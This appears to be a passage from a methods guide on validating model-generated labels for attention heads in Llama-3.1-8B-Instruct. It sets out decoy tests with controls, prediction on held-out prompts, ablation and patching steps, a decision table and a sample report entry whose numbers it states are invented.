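In the decoy test, a judge could ignore the label and pick the ten most similar tokens, because the hidden tokens often resemble one another and the decoys do not. Taking all ten decoys from one other head's list removes most of this cue, because the decoys then form a rival theme. On a prompt such as "The capital city of Japan is", a judge could guess from the prompt alone that a head promotes city words. A label that lists the tokens it came from, such as "cities, Cities, towns", can pass a test on other spellings of those words without naming a theme.

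The simplest safeguard is to also run every automatic test with no label and with another head's label. Suppose a judge gets 85% right with the real label, 75% with none and 60% with a wrong one. The label added 10 points, which is the number to report. The 25-point gap between the real and wrong labels is partly due to the wrong label lowering the judge's accuracy. A fixed rule that ignores the text, like Chen's, is also worth including if the test items could have a regular structure.

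### A protocol for one head

Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a convenient example because its published lists suggest two different labels. The steps below run the tests from least to most effort, so that a bad label fails early.

1. **Collect the lists.** Choose prompts from about ten tasks, plus ordinary text, and set half of each aside. Record the head's output at the last position, and keep the top and bottom 20 distinct words with their scores. Compare the plain projection with one that includes the effect of later layers.
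2. **Write the labels.** Give the labelling model half the words from each list, let it abstain, and save every answer. Here it might suggest "words for settlements" for the capital prompts and "plural name of the kind of thing the prompt asks for" for all the prompts together.
3. **Test the hidden words.** Mix the other half of each list with matched decoys. Run the judge with the real label, no label and another head's label, and run the whole procedure on shuffled lists.
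4. **Predict new cases.** Before looking at the prompts set aside, write down what each label implies. For "The river that flows through Paris is", the broader label predicts "rivers", and the narrower one predicts words for settlements or nothing. For a story that mentions Paris without asking anything, the broader label predicts no theme.
5. **Change the head's output.** Replace it with its average and measure the answers, not only the logits of the theme words. Do the same for each of the other 31 heads in the layer. Then remove only the theme component. Finally, insert the head's average output from capital prompts into "Japan:", and use its output from company prompts as the control.
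6. **Look for backups and other roles.** If the ablation has no effect, repeat it with all heads that have the same label. Read the texts on which the head writes its longest vectors, and count how many fit the label.

The results lead to different decisions:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The judge does no better with the label than without it | Reject the label and record that no pattern was found |
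| The label fits the hidden words but fails on new tasks | Narrow it to the task it came from |
| It predicts new prompts, but interventions have no effect | Accept it as a description of what the head writes, with no claim about the model's answers |
| Ablation has an effect, but removing the theme component does not | Report that the head matters and that the label may not explain why |
| The label passes all the tests on several tasks | Accept it for those tasks |

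The published lists for this head already show that the label "words for settlements" fits only the capital prompts. The broader label looks better, but the list for the instrument prompt is noisy and supports it only weakly. If many of the new tasks also produced noisy lists, the label would have to name the tasks it applies to.

A single head may also be too weak to change the model's answers in step 5, since Yang and colleagues patched whole groups of heads. A null result for this head alone would be weak evidence about whether the group matters, and the report should give results for both the head and the group.

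Other researchers need enough detail to repeat the work and to see what was tried. This includes the model version, the projection formula, the prompts, the value of k, the labelling prompt and the number of labels that failed before one passed. Each score should stand next to its controls. An entry for this head might read as follows, with invented numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | On factual prompts, raises plural nouns for the kind of answer required |
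| Where it holds | 7 of 10 tasks; fails on instruments, antonyms and plurals |
| Hidden words | Judge 84% correct, against 71% without the label and 58% with a wrong one |
| Shuffled lists | 2 of 50 passed the same test |
| New prompts | Predicted noun in the top ten on 61 of 80, and on 3 of 80 where the label predicted none |
| Ablation | Accuracy fell by 2 points; 9 of the other 31 heads in the layer had a larger effect |
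| Patching | No clear effect alone; 31% of wrong answers corrected together with 14 similar heads |
| Ordinary text | 22 of the 50 strongest examples fit the label |
| Decision | Accepted for what the head writes on seven tasks; role in the model's answers not established |
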